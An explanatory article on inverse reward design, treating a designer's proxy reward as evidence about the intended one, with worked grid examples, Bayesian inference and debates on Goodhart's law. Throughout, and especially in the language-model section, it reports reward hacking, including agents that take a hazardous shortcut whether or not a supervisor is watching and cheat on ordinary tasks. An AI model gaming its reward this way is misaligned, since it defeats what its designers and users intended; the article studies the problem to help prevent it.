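# Risk-averse planning over uncertain rewards: inverse reward design and the rules that followed it

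## Rewards, designers' mistakes and uncertainty about what was meant

A reward function assigns numbers to what an AI system does, and the system picks the behaviour with the highest total. Designers write the function with particular situations in mind, and in other situations it may give high numbers to behaviour they don't want. Risk-averse planning over uncertain rewards is a family of methods for this problem. The system treats several reward functions as candidates for what the designer wanted, gives each a probability, and acts cautiously where they differ. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed an influential version, which treats the function the designer wrote as evidence about the one the designer meant.

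### Decision processes and rewards

The usual model of such a system is the Markov decision process. It has states (a robot's location, for instance), actions, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A reward function gives each state a number, and a horizon fixes how many steps the system has. A policy specifies which action to take in every state at every step. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that occurs. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, which is the total reward averaged over the probabilities in the transition rule.

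The model leaves open where the reward function comes from. Somebody has to supply it, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that it takes a simple form, a weighted sum of features. A feature is a measurable property of a trajectory, such as the number of grass cells it crosses. If φ(ξ) is the list of feature values for a trajectory ξ, and w is the list of weights, then

r(ξ; w) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … = w·φ(ξ).

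In one experiment, a target cell is worth +1, a dirt cell +0.1 and a grass cell −0.2. A path that crosses four dirt cells and one grass cell to reach the target scores 0.4 − 0.2 + 1 = 1.2.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) point out in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* that a weighted sum is less restrictive than it looks, because each feature can be an arbitrarily complicated function of the state. But the features must be able to express what the designer cares about. If a robot's only terrain features are red, green and blue colour values, probably no weighting of them comes close to what the designer wants.

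The *proxy reward* is the function the designer wrote down. The *intended reward*, which the papers usually call the true reward, captures what the designer wants in every environment, including those the designer never thought about. The *training environment* is the set of situations the designer had in mind when writing the proxy. A *new environment* is a situation the designer did not consider, in which the system must act.

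For a few tasks, the proxy and the intended reward coincide. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, gives the example of chess, where the reward is +1 for a won position, −1 for a lost one and 0 for everything else. A player cares about the queen only as a means of winning, so the reward doesn't need a separate value for the queen. Most tasks have far too many relevant states to specify rewards this way, and their ends are harder to tell from means.

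Small errors in a reward function can also have large effects. Van Roy describes a process with three states. The system spends a long time in the first state, at reward 0, before it reaches the second. The second gives a reward of −1 per step and leads to the third, which gives a large reward M and returns the system to the first. The right policy passes through the second state as fast as it can. But suppose the designer gives the second state a reward of M/20 because it leads to the third. If M is large and the wait in the first state is long enough, the best policy under this proxy is to stay in the second state forever. Under the intended reward, that policy earns −1 per step, the worst possible average in the example.

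### Two ways a proxy goes wrong

Following *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), researchers commonly distinguish two failures. A *negative side effect* occurs when the objective covers one task and leaves out the rest of the environment. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will knock over a vase in its path. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could break many other things, and nobody can list them all.

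The corresponding case in *Inverse Reward Design* involves lava. Alice, an engineer, wants a robot to reach a target. She expects grass and dirt, and writes a proxy reward that favours short paths and avoids grass where possible. Her training environment contains no lava, so the lava feature is zero on every trajectory, and its weight has no effect on the robot's behaviour, whether it is +100 or −100. No test in that environment could have shown Alice that the weight was wrong. When the robot meets lava, the weight does affect its behaviour, and a robot that takes the proxy literally may drive straight through.

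*Reward hacking* occurs when the written objective has an easy solution that scores well but defeats the objective's purpose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model it with two sensors. In the training environment, both identify every kind of terrain correctly, so it doesn't matter which one the proxy relies on. In the new environment, some lava cells register as "target" on one sensor and "grass" on the other. If the proxy relies on the sensor that reads "target", the robot heads for the lava.

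The same thing has happened outside a toy grid. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a system that researchers trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. They used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score went with finishing the race, but players score by hitting targets along the route. The system found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, the system scored about 20 percent more than human players on average.

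*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls a proxy and an intended reward *hackable* if one policy scores higher than another under the proxy but lower under the intended reward. Driving through the lava and driving around it are two such policies, as are circling the lagoon and finishing the race. Side effects arise from an omission and reward hacking from a correlation that breaks, but both fit this definition, so a method that deals with uncertainty about the intended reward may help with both. A single such pair of policies is enough to make the two rewards hackable, whether or not any training process would find it, and the paper concludes that a proxy must meet demanding standards before it is safe to optimise.

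The same problem occurs in language models. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, note that developers have reported reward hacking in their documentation for recent frontier models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, recorded cheating in 0.8 percent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen; both reports date from November 2026.

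The closest recent work to the grid experiments is *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026), which turned a set of small grid environments into text. Models were scored on a visible reward and on a hidden measure of the designer's intent, and the two could differ. In one environment, a shortcut crosses a hazardous region and a supervisor is present only some of the time. All four models tested took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present, and GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the visible reward against 13.39 on the hidden one. The models may have done this partly out of ignorance, since the prompts gave neither the goal nor the reward structure. When the researchers told one model the goal of a boat-race grid, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96. Ignorance is a less likely explanation for the training results. When the researchers trained smaller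 models, of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the visible reward, the visible score rose while the hidden score failed to improve and sometimes fell.

### Uncertainty about the reward and uncertainty about the outcome

If a robot crossing ice slips one time in ten, the transition rule already includes that chance, and the robot is uncertain only about what its action will cause. A robot at the edge of unfamiliar red ground may know exactly where it will be after four steps but not whether its designer would object to the route. Brown and colleagues call the risk from chance outcomes *aleatoric* and the risk from not knowing the right reward *epistemic*. According to Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, most earlier work on risk-averse and robust planning took the reward as known and guarded against surprises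 in how the environment behaves.

Slips on the ice average out over many trips, but a mistake about the reward does not. If crossing the red ground does damage the designer cares about, the hundredth crossing is as bad as the first. Practice doesn't help unless the robot observes something that carries information about the intended reward. Driving over red ground teaches the robot about traction, but it has to learn what the designer wants from the designer or from evidence the designer has left.

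Bayesian inference is the standard way to use such traces. The system starts with a list of *reward hypotheses*, each a candidate for the intended reward. The *prior* is the probability it gives each hypothesis before looking at the evidence. The *likelihood* is how probable that evidence would be if the hypothesis were correct. The system multiplies prior by likelihood for each hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This gives the *posterior*, the probability of each hypothesis after taking the evidence into account.

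According to Javed and colleagues, the evidence can be demonstrations of the task, people's preferences between demonstrated trajectories, or a proxy reward that a person wrote. Inverse reward design handles the last case. The prior can come from earlier tasks or from general considerations. For example, Amodei and colleagues suggested in 2016 that a system could start by assuming that random changes to the world are more likely to be bad than good, because people have already arranged their surroundings roughly to their liking. The posterior seldom has a simple formula when the reward functions are realistic, so a computer draws samples from it instead. This gives the planner a finite list of hypotheses and their probabilities.

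### A robot at the edge of red ground

Three hypotheses are enough to show how the methods differ. A robot has an errand on the far side of a stretch of red ground, a kind of ground that did not appear in the training environment. It can stay put, take a long detour over known ground, or take a shortcut across the red ground.

| Reward hypothesis | Posterior probability | Stay | Detour | Shortcut |
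|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red ground is ordinary ground | 0.90 | 0 | +6 | +10 |
| 2. Crossing red ground is destructive | 0.09 | 0 | +6 | −30 |
| 3. Any movement is harmful | 0.01 | 0 | −20 | −20 |

Each entry is an expected total, so it already accounts for the chances of slipping or stalling. The only remaining uncertainty is about the reward.

The probabilities are invented, but a short calculation shows how evidence could produce them. Suppose the priors are 0.75, 0.075 and 0.175. The evidence is a proxy that rewards reaching targets, written for an environment without red ground. A designer who wanted the robot to avoid red ground and a designer who did not mind it would be equally likely to write that proxy, so hypotheses 1 and 2 get the same likelihood, say 0.42. A designer who thought all movement harmful would be very unlikely to write it, so hypothesis 3 gets 0.02. The products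 are 0.315, 0.0315 and 0.0035, and dividing each by their sum, 0.35, gives 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The evidence nearly rules out the idea that all movement is harmful, but ordinary red ground is still ten times as probable as destructive red ground, as it was before the robot saw the proxy.

The column of zeros is a convention. The table gives each option's reward minus the reward of staying put under the same hypothesis, so staying put is the *reference point*, with a reward of zero under every hypothesis. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) observes that most approaches to side effects make a similar comparison with what would happen if the system did nothing. But doing nothing is not always safe. Amodei and colleagues mention a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box. That danger doesn't arise here, because the robot carries nothing and nobody is waiting behind it.

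To choose, the robot needs an *aggregation rule*, which turns an option's rewards under all the hypotheses into one score. The simplest is the average, weighted by posterior probability:

- Shortcut: 0.90 × 10 + 0.09 × (−30) + 0.01 × (−20) = 6.1
- Detour: 0.90 × 6 + 0.09 × 6 + 0.01 × (−20) = 5.74
- Stay: 0

A robot that averages over the hypotheses takes the shortcut. The possible destruction lowers the shortcut's score by 2.7 points, but it is only one term in the sum. A small change in the probabilities would reverse the choice. If one percentage point moved from hypothesis 1 to hypothesis 2, the shortcut would fall to 5.7 while the detour stayed at 5.74. Hardly anyone could claim to know the probability of a designer's unstated wish that precisely.

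Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise a more basic objection to averaging. When rewards are weighted sums of features, a trajectory's average reward over all the hypotheses, Σ pᵢ(wᵢ·φ(ξ)), equals (Σ pᵢwᵢ)·φ(ξ), its reward under a single function with the average weights. A planner that averages therefore behaves exactly as if it were certain of that function. The spread between +10 and −30 doesn't affect its choice, and inferring a whole range of hypotheses only improves its point estimate. For this reason, they turned to risk-averse rules, which respond to the spread as well as the average.

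Taking the shortcut is an example of *recklessness*, which means choosing an option that is disastrous under a credible hypothesis. The robot would accept a 9 percent chance of losing 30 in order to gain 4 over the detour, which is fine under hypotheses 1 and 2. The opposite fault is *paralysis*, which means rejecting every useful option because each one is bad under some hypothesis. Both routes score −20 under hypothesis 3, so a robot that refuses any option that scores badly under any hypothesis stays where it is, even though the detour scores +6 with 99 percent probability. Brown and colleagues describe the same two faults in policies learned from demonstrations, as "overly aggressive" and "overly conservative" behaviour. Their example of excessive caution is an autonomous car that never merges onto a busy highway.

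How much caution is right depends on the stakes. In another of their examples, a car that detects an unfamiliar object in the road ought to slow down or change lanes, but much less is at risk when a vacuuming robot comes across an unfamiliar floor pattern. With the stakes in the table, the detour seems the sensible choice, though its column also contains a −20, not far from the −30 that counts against the shortcut. A rule that recommends the detour has to treat a 9 percent chance of disaster as a reason to avoid the shortcut, yet accept a 1 percent chance of one nearly as bad.

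## Inverse reward design: reading the proxy as evidence

The posterior for the robot at the red ground used made-up likelihoods. Inverse reward design instead calculates them from a model of how a designer chooses a proxy reward, then infers from the proxy what the designer may have wanted.

### The reward design problem and its inverse

Reward design began as an optimisation problem. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, distinguish the reward that drives a learning agent from the *fitness* by which an outsider judges it. Their optimal reward function is the one that gives a particular agent the highest expected fitness over a range of environments, and it need not equal fitness. In one experiment, an agent lives in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for every step on which it isn't hungry, but it can't eat while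 thirsty. Of the 3,240 reward functions they tried, the simplest kind, which rewards only fitness, did very poorly. The best one also penalised being hungry and thirsty (−0.05) slightly more than being hungry alone (−0.01), although thirst has no direct effect on fitness.

In that study, a gap between the reward and the goal makes up for the limits of the learner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put the limits in the designer, who makes mistakes. Their version of the reward design problem has four parts:

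- the intended reward r*, which the designer has in mind but can't write down;
- a world model M̃, which is the training environment without any reward attached;
- a set R̃ of proxy rewards that the designer could write;
- an agent model π(ξ | r̃, M̃), the probability that the robot follows trajectory ξ in the training environment if it receives proxy r̃.

The designer tries to pick the proxy whose resulting behaviour earns the most intended reward in M̃. In the *inverse* problem, the robot doesn't know r*. It is given the proxy the designer picked and a space R of reward hypotheses, and it must infer which hypothesis is r*, or at least how probable each one is. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up in which the system also questions the designer, states that the robot must already know the chosen proxy, the alternatives to it and the agent model.

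Researchers call the neighbouring method, which learns from demonstrations, *inverse reinforcement learning*. A written proxy needs its own account of how the evidence arose.

### How likely is a designer to write this proxy?

The central assumption is that a designer is likely to write a proxy to the extent that the behaviour it produces in the training environment earns high intended reward. The proxy doesn't have to resemble the intended reward, and it doesn't have to work anywhere else. In symbols, with w̃ for the proxy's weights and w* for the weights of the intended reward,

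P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp( β · E[ w*·φ(ξ) ] ), where ξ follows π(ξ | w̃, M̃).

The term w*·φ(ξ) is the intended reward of a trajectory. E averages it over the trajectories the robot would follow in the training environment if it optimised the proxy. The proxy therefore enters the formula only through the behaviour it causes. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the values still need rescaling to add up to 1 over all the proxies in R̃.

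The parameter β sets how reliably the designer picks a good proxy. At β = 0, every proxy is equally likely, so the choice carries no information. As β grows, the proxy with the best results takes nearly all the probability. Because β appears only multiplied by the reward, doubling β and halving every weight leaves the designer's choices unchanged. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly notes that misjudging the reliability of experts who demonstrate a task amounts to rescaling their reward. So a value of β means little until a prior fixes how large the weights can be.

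Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also need an agent model and use the maximum-entropy one, in which the probability of a trajectory ξ is proportional to exp(w̃·φ(ξ)). The designer expects the robot to usually take the best route under the proxy and sometimes a slightly worse one.

The formula simplifies because w* doesn't vary from one trajectory to the next. The average intended reward is w*·φ̃, where φ̃ lists the average count of each feature under the proxy's behaviour, such as 4 dirt cells, 1 grass cell and 1 target. The robot plans once with the proxy in the training environment, counts the features and stores the counts.

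### The posterior and its costly constant

Written out with its rescaling, the likelihood is exp(β w·φ̃) divided by the sum of the same expression over every proxy the designer could have written. Multiplying by the prior P(w) gives the posterior for a hypothesis w:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z̃(w), where Z̃(w) = ∫ exp(β w·φ̃ᵥ) dv.

The integral runs over all possible proxies v, and φ̃ᵥ is the feature list that proxy v would have produced.

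The constant Z̃(w) keeps a hypothesis from gaining probability just because it assigns high rewards. Suppose one hypothesis gives every path in the training environment a reward of 100. The numerator would be enormous for every proxy, but so would every term in Z̃(w). After the division, all proxies are equally likely under this hypothesis, as they should be, because a designer who liked every path equally would have no reason to prefer one proxy.

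Z̃(w) is also the part that takes the most computation, because the robot has to solve a planning problem with v as the reward to find each φ̃ᵥ, and R̃ may contain infinitely many proxies. Bayesian methods usually avoid computing the posterior's overall constant by comparing two hypotheses at a time, which cancels it. But Z̃(w) doesn't cancel, because it differs from one hypothesis to the next. Statisticians call such a problem *doubly intractable*.

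### A small inference by hand

The sum is short enough to do by hand with two proxies and three candidates for the true reward. Suppose a training environment has a dirt path and a grass path to the target, and no lava. The designer can write a dirt proxy or a grass proxy, and the robot follows the corresponding path exactly. Candidate A gives the dirt path 10 and the grass path 6. Candidate B gives the same rewards but also subtracts 50 for crossing lava. Candidate C gives the dirt path 6 and the grass path 10. The three candidates have equal priors, β is 1, and the designer writes the dirt proxy.

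Under A, its likelihood is e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + e⁶) = 0.982. Under C, it is e⁶ / (e⁶ + e¹⁰) = 0.018.

| Candidate | Dirt path | Grass path | Likelihood of the dirt proxy | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Lava doesn't matter | 10 | 6 | 0.982 | 0.496 |
| B. Lava costs 50 | 10 | 6 | 0.982 | 0.496 |
| C. Grass is better than dirt | 6 | 10 | 0.018 | 0.009 |

The proxy almost rules out C but doesn't distinguish A from B, which are equally likely. If the robot now encounters a dirt path with lava across it, that path is worth 10 under A and −40 under B.

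Changing β doesn't resolve the uncertainty about lava. At β = 0.1, the posterior is 0.374 for A, 0.374 for B and 0.251 for C. Assuming a less reliable designer leaves more doubt about grass and dirt, but A and B remain equally likely at any β because their ratio is the same as in the prior, as it was for the two hypotheses about red ground. Inverse reward design can identify the questions that training left open, but the relative probabilities of the answers have to come from the prior.

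The result would have been very different if the training environment had contained lava and the dirt path had crossed it. Under B, the dirt path would have been worth −40 and the grass path 6, so a designer with those preferences would have written the dirt proxy with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. The same proxy would then have ruled B out, even though it still did not mention lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the way people interpret language. Listeners usually take "some of the apples are red" to mean that not all of them are, although the words don't strictly imply it, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Linguists call this *pragmatic* interpretation. Recent models of it start with a literal listener, who takes words at their dictionary meaning. The speaker chooses words that would give this listener the right idea, and a more sophisticated listener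 infers what the speaker meant from that choice. The designer is like the speaker, a robot that optimises the proxy as written is like the literal listener, and a robot that uses inverse reward design is like the sophisticated one. If the designer didn't mention lava when it lay in the path, the robot can infer that the designer probably didn't mind it. If the environment had no lava, mentioning it would have changed nothing, so the robot learns nothing from the omission.

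The comparison also shows that the model assumes the designer is writing for a robot that will take the proxy literally. A designer who knew the robot would reinterpret the proxy might write a different one, and the formula doesn't account for that.

### Two approximations

Outside toy cases, the robot has to estimate Z̃(w). One way is to draw a limited sample of proxies, plan with each of them, and add up the results:

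Ẑ(w) = exp(β w·φ_w) + Σᵢ exp(β w·φᵢ).

Here φᵢ is the feature list from the i-th sampled proxy, and φ_w is the list the robot would get by using the hypothesis w itself as the proxy. (The published equation prints the first term without its exponential, apparently by mistake.) Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in experiments that including the φ_w term helped, probably because a designer who intends w can hardly do better than to write w, so this term tends to be the largest. A sample that missed it would make Ẑ(w) too small and w look too probable.

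Their other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over trajectories:

P̂(w | w̃) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃) / ( ∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ )^β.

In maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a demonstration with features φ̃ has probability exp(w·φ̃) / ∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ under hypothesis w. Raising this to the power β gives the probability of β independent demonstrations, which is the expression above. The robot can therefore compute what the proxy would make it do in the training environment, treat that behaviour as β demonstrations from the designer, and run an existing algorithm on them. A larger β represents more trust in the designer.

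The shortcut ignores which other proxies the designer could have written. Suppose the designer in the small inference could have written either of two proxies that lead to the dirt path, or one that leads to the grass path. The exact calculation then gives C a posterior of about 0.018, twice the earlier figure, because a designer who preferred grass could have gone wrong in two ways. The imaginary demonstrations still give 0.009, since the available paths are the same. The difference hardly matters when the hypotheses are this far apart. But the exact posterior depends on R̃, the set of proxies the designer might have written, and nobody can list that set for a real designer. The approximation doesn't need R̃, which is an advantage in addition to its speed.

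### What designers actually do

Two surveys suggest that people do choose rewards by their effects in training. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on eight publications whose authors described their design process. In all eight cases, the designers started with a linear reward function and adjusted its weights or features by trial and error until the algorithm learned a satisfactory policy. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, 92 percent of whom had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. These designers keep a proxy because the behaviour it produces looks right to them, roughly as the central assumption describes.

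The robot may not know these circumstances. Of ten papers that *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* examined closely, only one thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step. The reviewers had to write to the other nine papers' authors. If other researchers can't reconstruct a training environment from the published account, a robot will often lack the M̃ it needs.

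The learning algorithm is part of the circumstances too. Booth and colleagues asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could in a version of the hungry-and-thirsty grid, choosing the algorithm, its settings and the four numbers that made up the reward. Of these experts, 68 percent fitted their reward to their particular algorithm or settings, and 53 percent wrote functions whose optimal policy departed significantly from the task. Booth and colleagues see their work as support for inverse reward design, since it shows experts writing rewards that aren't faithful specifications. But it also shows how the inference could fail. The robot computes φ̃ with an agent model, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model is a nearly optimal planner. For about half of these experts, such a planner would have produced behaviour that the expert didn't want and may never have seen, and the robot would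 have treated that behaviour as evidence of what the expert wanted.

The same study casts doubt on the assumption that designers' errors are random. Many of the experts treated the reward as a grade for each individual step, while the algorithm maximises the total over all steps. This shared misunderstanding pushes different designers' proxies in similar directions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their error model is simple and leave systematic biases to later work.

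Independence matters more when a robot combines several proxies. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate proxy for each environment. It assumes that, given the intended reward, each proxy depends only on its own environment, so the robot can multiply the likelihoods. In the small inference, one dirt proxy favours A over C by about 55 to 1, and two independent ones would favour it by about 3,000 to 1. If the designer simply repeated an earlier mistake in the second environment, the odds should stay at about 55 to 1.

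*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a different account of where proxies come from. It assumes that, given the intended reward, the proxy is independent of the environment. One example it describes is a proxy inferred from the designer's choices between pairs of trajectories. Under this assumption, the designer's errors are unrelated to the environment the designer was looking at, so the robot can't use the training environment to tell which weights were tested and which are accidental.

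In a growing number of projects, a language model writes the reward function. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which a model proposes reward functions as code, the system trains a policy on each, and the results guide the next round. In one run on a button-pressing task, the system kept the best of eight proposals, which led to 89 percent success, while the worst led to none. This loop suits inverse reward design in some ways, because the software can record the training environment, the learning algorithm and every rejected alternative, and because most of the proposed functions are weighted sums.

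However, many of these systems select rewards by a benchmark score, which is also a proxy. On two simulated walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies scored above 75 percent of the benchmark's own reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. In another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it once pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. A robot that inferred the designer's intention from reward functions selected this way would recover whatever the benchmark measures, and would treat pressing too hard as part of that intention.

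### Designers of unknown rationality

All of this depends on a model of the designer, which the robot can't learn from the same data. Mindermann and Armstrong prove this for human behaviour in general in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They call any rule that turns a reward function into behaviour a *planner*, which includes the person's biases and mistakes. Even if an observer knew exactly what a person would do in every state, many pairs of planner and reward function would fit that behaviour.

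Some of the pairs of reward and planner that fit a person's behaviour are absurd. One has the person perfectly rational and wanting only to perform exactly the actions they perform. Another has them acting from fixed habit, with no preferences. A third has them wanting the opposite of what they seem to want and being reliably bad at getting it. Reversing both the reward and the planner in any sensible pair gives another pair that fits the behaviour equally well.

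Preferring simple explanations, a common way to choose among too many, doesn't work here. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates the pair. In any reasonable programming language, the absurd pairs come close to the minimum length, and a reversed pair is about as short as the original. The sensible pair is probably longer, because it has to encode detailed facts about human bias, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. They argue informally for this last claim and label it a conjecture, but the reversal result doesn't depend on it.

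Writing a reward function is also behaviour, so the same problem applies. The small inference assumed that the planner has β = 1. With β = −1, the designer would tend to choose the proxy with the worst results, and a designer with C's preferences would write the dirt proxy with probability 0.982. If the robot considers β = 1 and β = −1 equally likely, the likelihood of the dirt proxy averages 0.5 under each of the three candidates, so the posterior equals the prior and the robot learns nothing from the proxy.

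Hardly anyone would give a perverse designer equal odds, but people bring that judgement to the data. Mindermann and Armstrong call it a *normative assumption*. Assuming a positive β is easy to accept. Choosing assumptions is harder for the experts who graded individual steps, because somebody has to decide which features of their proxies were mistakes and which were preferences. Mindermann and Armstrong don't regard the task as hopeless. They see many options between assuming noisy rationality and assuming nothing, and they point out that people often agree when they judge each other's irrationality.

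### When no hypothesis is close to the truth

Bayesian inference redistributes probability among the hypotheses it starts with. If those don't include the intended reward or anything like it, more evidence can't add it. Statisticians call the assumption that the truth is among the starting hypotheses *realizability*.

The robot with nothing but colour values for terrain features, an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, shows how badly this can turn out. Their maps show targets in yellow, grass in green and lava in red. In idealised colour values, yellow is one unit of red plus one unit of green. If the reward is a weighted sum of the colour values, then

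reward(target) = reward(lava) + reward(grass).

Suppose the inference has correctly established that the target is worth +1 and grass −0.2. Lava must then be worth +1.2. More generally, every hypothesis in which the target is good and grass is bad gives lava a higher reward than the target. All the hypotheses that fit the training behaviour are therefore wrong about lava in the same way. This leaves the robot with no uncertainty about lava, so a planner that is cautious where hypotheses differ has no reason to avoid it.

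This failure is worse than ordinary ignorance, because a wide posterior at least represents the robot's uncertainty. Adding a feature for lava would fix the example, but a designer who had thought of lava could have penalised it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also tested richer raw features with no indicator for lava. A linear function of these features could still penalise lava.

Small mismatches are less worrying. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers an expert whose behaviour doesn't match the intended reward but does match a nearby one in every environment. The learned reward then transfers to new environments about as well as the expert's own behaviour does. This guarantee covers learning from demonstrations and requires a nearby reward, which the colour-coded grid doesn't have.

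### Does Bayes beat Goodhart?

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Abram Demski argued that giving a system a probability distribution over many candidate rewards, instead of a single target, mostly doesn't avoid this problem. Demski also withdrew an earlier claim that it did for one form of the problem.

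Demski first argues that averaging several slightly wrong functions gives another slightly wrong function. The average may withstand more optimisation before it fails, but there is no obvious reason why it should never fail. For linear rewards, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues rejected plain averaging because of the same identity. Even if the true reward has a decent probability, a plan that scores badly under it can have the highest average. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the true hypothesis has probability 0.4. A plan that scores 0 under the truth and 1 under everything else averages 0.6, which beats the 0.4 average of a plan that scores 1 under the truth and 0 under everything else. Only when the true hypothesis has a probability above one half is a plan that is perfect under it guaranteed to average more than a plan that scores 0 under it.

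Demski concedes that this is the worst case. Hypotheses with high probability usually have it because they fit the same evidence, so they tend to agree, and a plan that is terrible under one will often be poor under the others. This agreement is less reassuring in inverse reward design because it comes from the training environment. Candidates A and B agree on every path there but differ by 50 points at the first lava cell.

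In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), Neth examines the premise that optimising a slightly wrong function does harm. In one example, true value is the sum of two features, x and y, which compete for limited resources, and the proxy measures only x. Optimising the proxy drives y to zero and leaves x at about 4.25. True value therefore falls from 6 to about 4.25 if both features began at 3, but rises from 4 to about 4.25 if both began at 2. Whether a flawed proxy does harm depends on how good things were beforehand and how far the neglected features can fall. A distribution over rewards helps because any feature that some hypotheses value will normally have some weight in the average, but a feature that no hypothesis includes can still be driven to zero, as y was.

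The first reply to Demski's post was evidently from Stuart Armstrong, whose claims Demski was answering. Armstrong agreed that realizability is necessary. He proposed to guarantee it by defining the desired reward as the output of a specified process for turning observations into values, and making the set of candidates large enough to include anything that process could produce. The process would contain normative assumptions, as in Armstrong's work with Mindermann. Demski preferred methods that don't need the true reward to be among the candidates, partly because a large enough set may be impractical and partly because people may not have an exact reward function to include.

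Armstrong also objected to the one-half threshold, which holds only if value is roughly proportional to resources. If losing some essential feature is catastrophic under the true reward, that loss sharply lowers the average, so the optimiser will tend to avoid it. Another exchange in the thread considers a system that gives even odds to a reward for paperclips and a reward for staples. It could make 100 of either or, say, 45 objects that serve as both. If value is proportional to quantity, the average favours making only one product, at 50 against 45, which leaves nothing under the other hypothesis. Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, returned to the contrast between linear and diminishing returns. A summary posted below that essay describes an extreme case in which only one of several options gives any reward and the system never sees the result. Maximising the average then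 means choosing the option most likely to be rewarded.

On one view, the trouble comes from the probabilities rather than from averaging. The *AISC team report*, a 2023 study of soft optimisation, says that maximising expected value would be the best policy for a system whose probabilities captured all the available information about its goals. No real system is in that position, the report explains, because priors are hard to specify, exact calculation may be impossible, and the actions that look best usually lie far from the cases for which the designers have data, so the choice depends heavily on the prior.

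Value functions can be combined in ways other than averaging. A risk-averse rule can keep the majority of hypotheses from overriding the true reward function, as long as the true one is among them. It can work even when the true one is missing, provided that every plan the designer would reject scores badly enough to be ruled out under some hypothesis with enough weight. Candidate B could rule out plans that cross lava even if its penalty of 50 were far from the designer's own figure. But in the colour-coded grid, every hypothesis that fits the training behaviour would send the robot into the lava, so no aggregation rule could keep it out.

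## Worst-case planning and the choice of a reference point

The obvious choice for a robot with a posterior over reward functions is the action with the highest expected reward. When rewards are weighted sums of features, this is the same as planning with the average weights, as the red-ground example showed, so the spread of the hypotheses does not affect the choice. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), adapting an earlier result by Ramachandran and Amir, proves the same for any distribution over reward functions of states. Total reward is a sum over steps, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the robot can average the reward of each state first, plan with those averages, and still maximize expected reward.

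Hadfield-Menell and colleagues rejected averaging because it ignores the spread of possible rewards. That is a fault only if the spread should affect the choice, and there is a serious argument that it shouldn't.

### The case for the average

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, recommends the plan with the highest average reward if the probabilities are right and a unit of reward means the same thing under every hypothesis. The reward function already measures how bad each outcome is. The −30 for the red ground is supposed to include every objection the designer has to a destructive crossing, so a robot that penalizes the shortcut further counts the same harm twice. If a thousand robots worked for a thousand designers whose wishes followed the probabilities in the table, the robots that took the shortcut would earn 6.1 on average, and those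 that took the detour would earn 5.74.

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) reaches the same conclusion for an agent that nobody will ever correct. As the expected wait for a correction grows without limit, the agent can't do better than maximise the average reward function.

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) also provide experimental support in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They generated 100 random grids, drew each cell's reward from the distribution they later used as the prior, and inferred the rewards from five short demonstrations per grid, so the posterior was about as close to correct as an experiment gets. They compared a policy that maximises average reward with a cautious one that maximises the average over the worst tenth of the posterior. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy 100, the two performed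 about equally under the true reward, scoring 75.4 and 75.8. Caution raised the worst-tenth average from 59.9 to 62.1 and lowered the overall posterior average from 112.1 to 107.7. (Posterior averages can exceed 100 because the true reward sets the scale.) With a faster, approximate inference method, the cautious policy gained less in the worst tenth, 49.7 against 49.0, and its overall average fell much further below the other policy's, 89.6 against 106.4.

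So risk aversion can be justified only if one of the two conditions fails or the simple argument leaves out something relevant.

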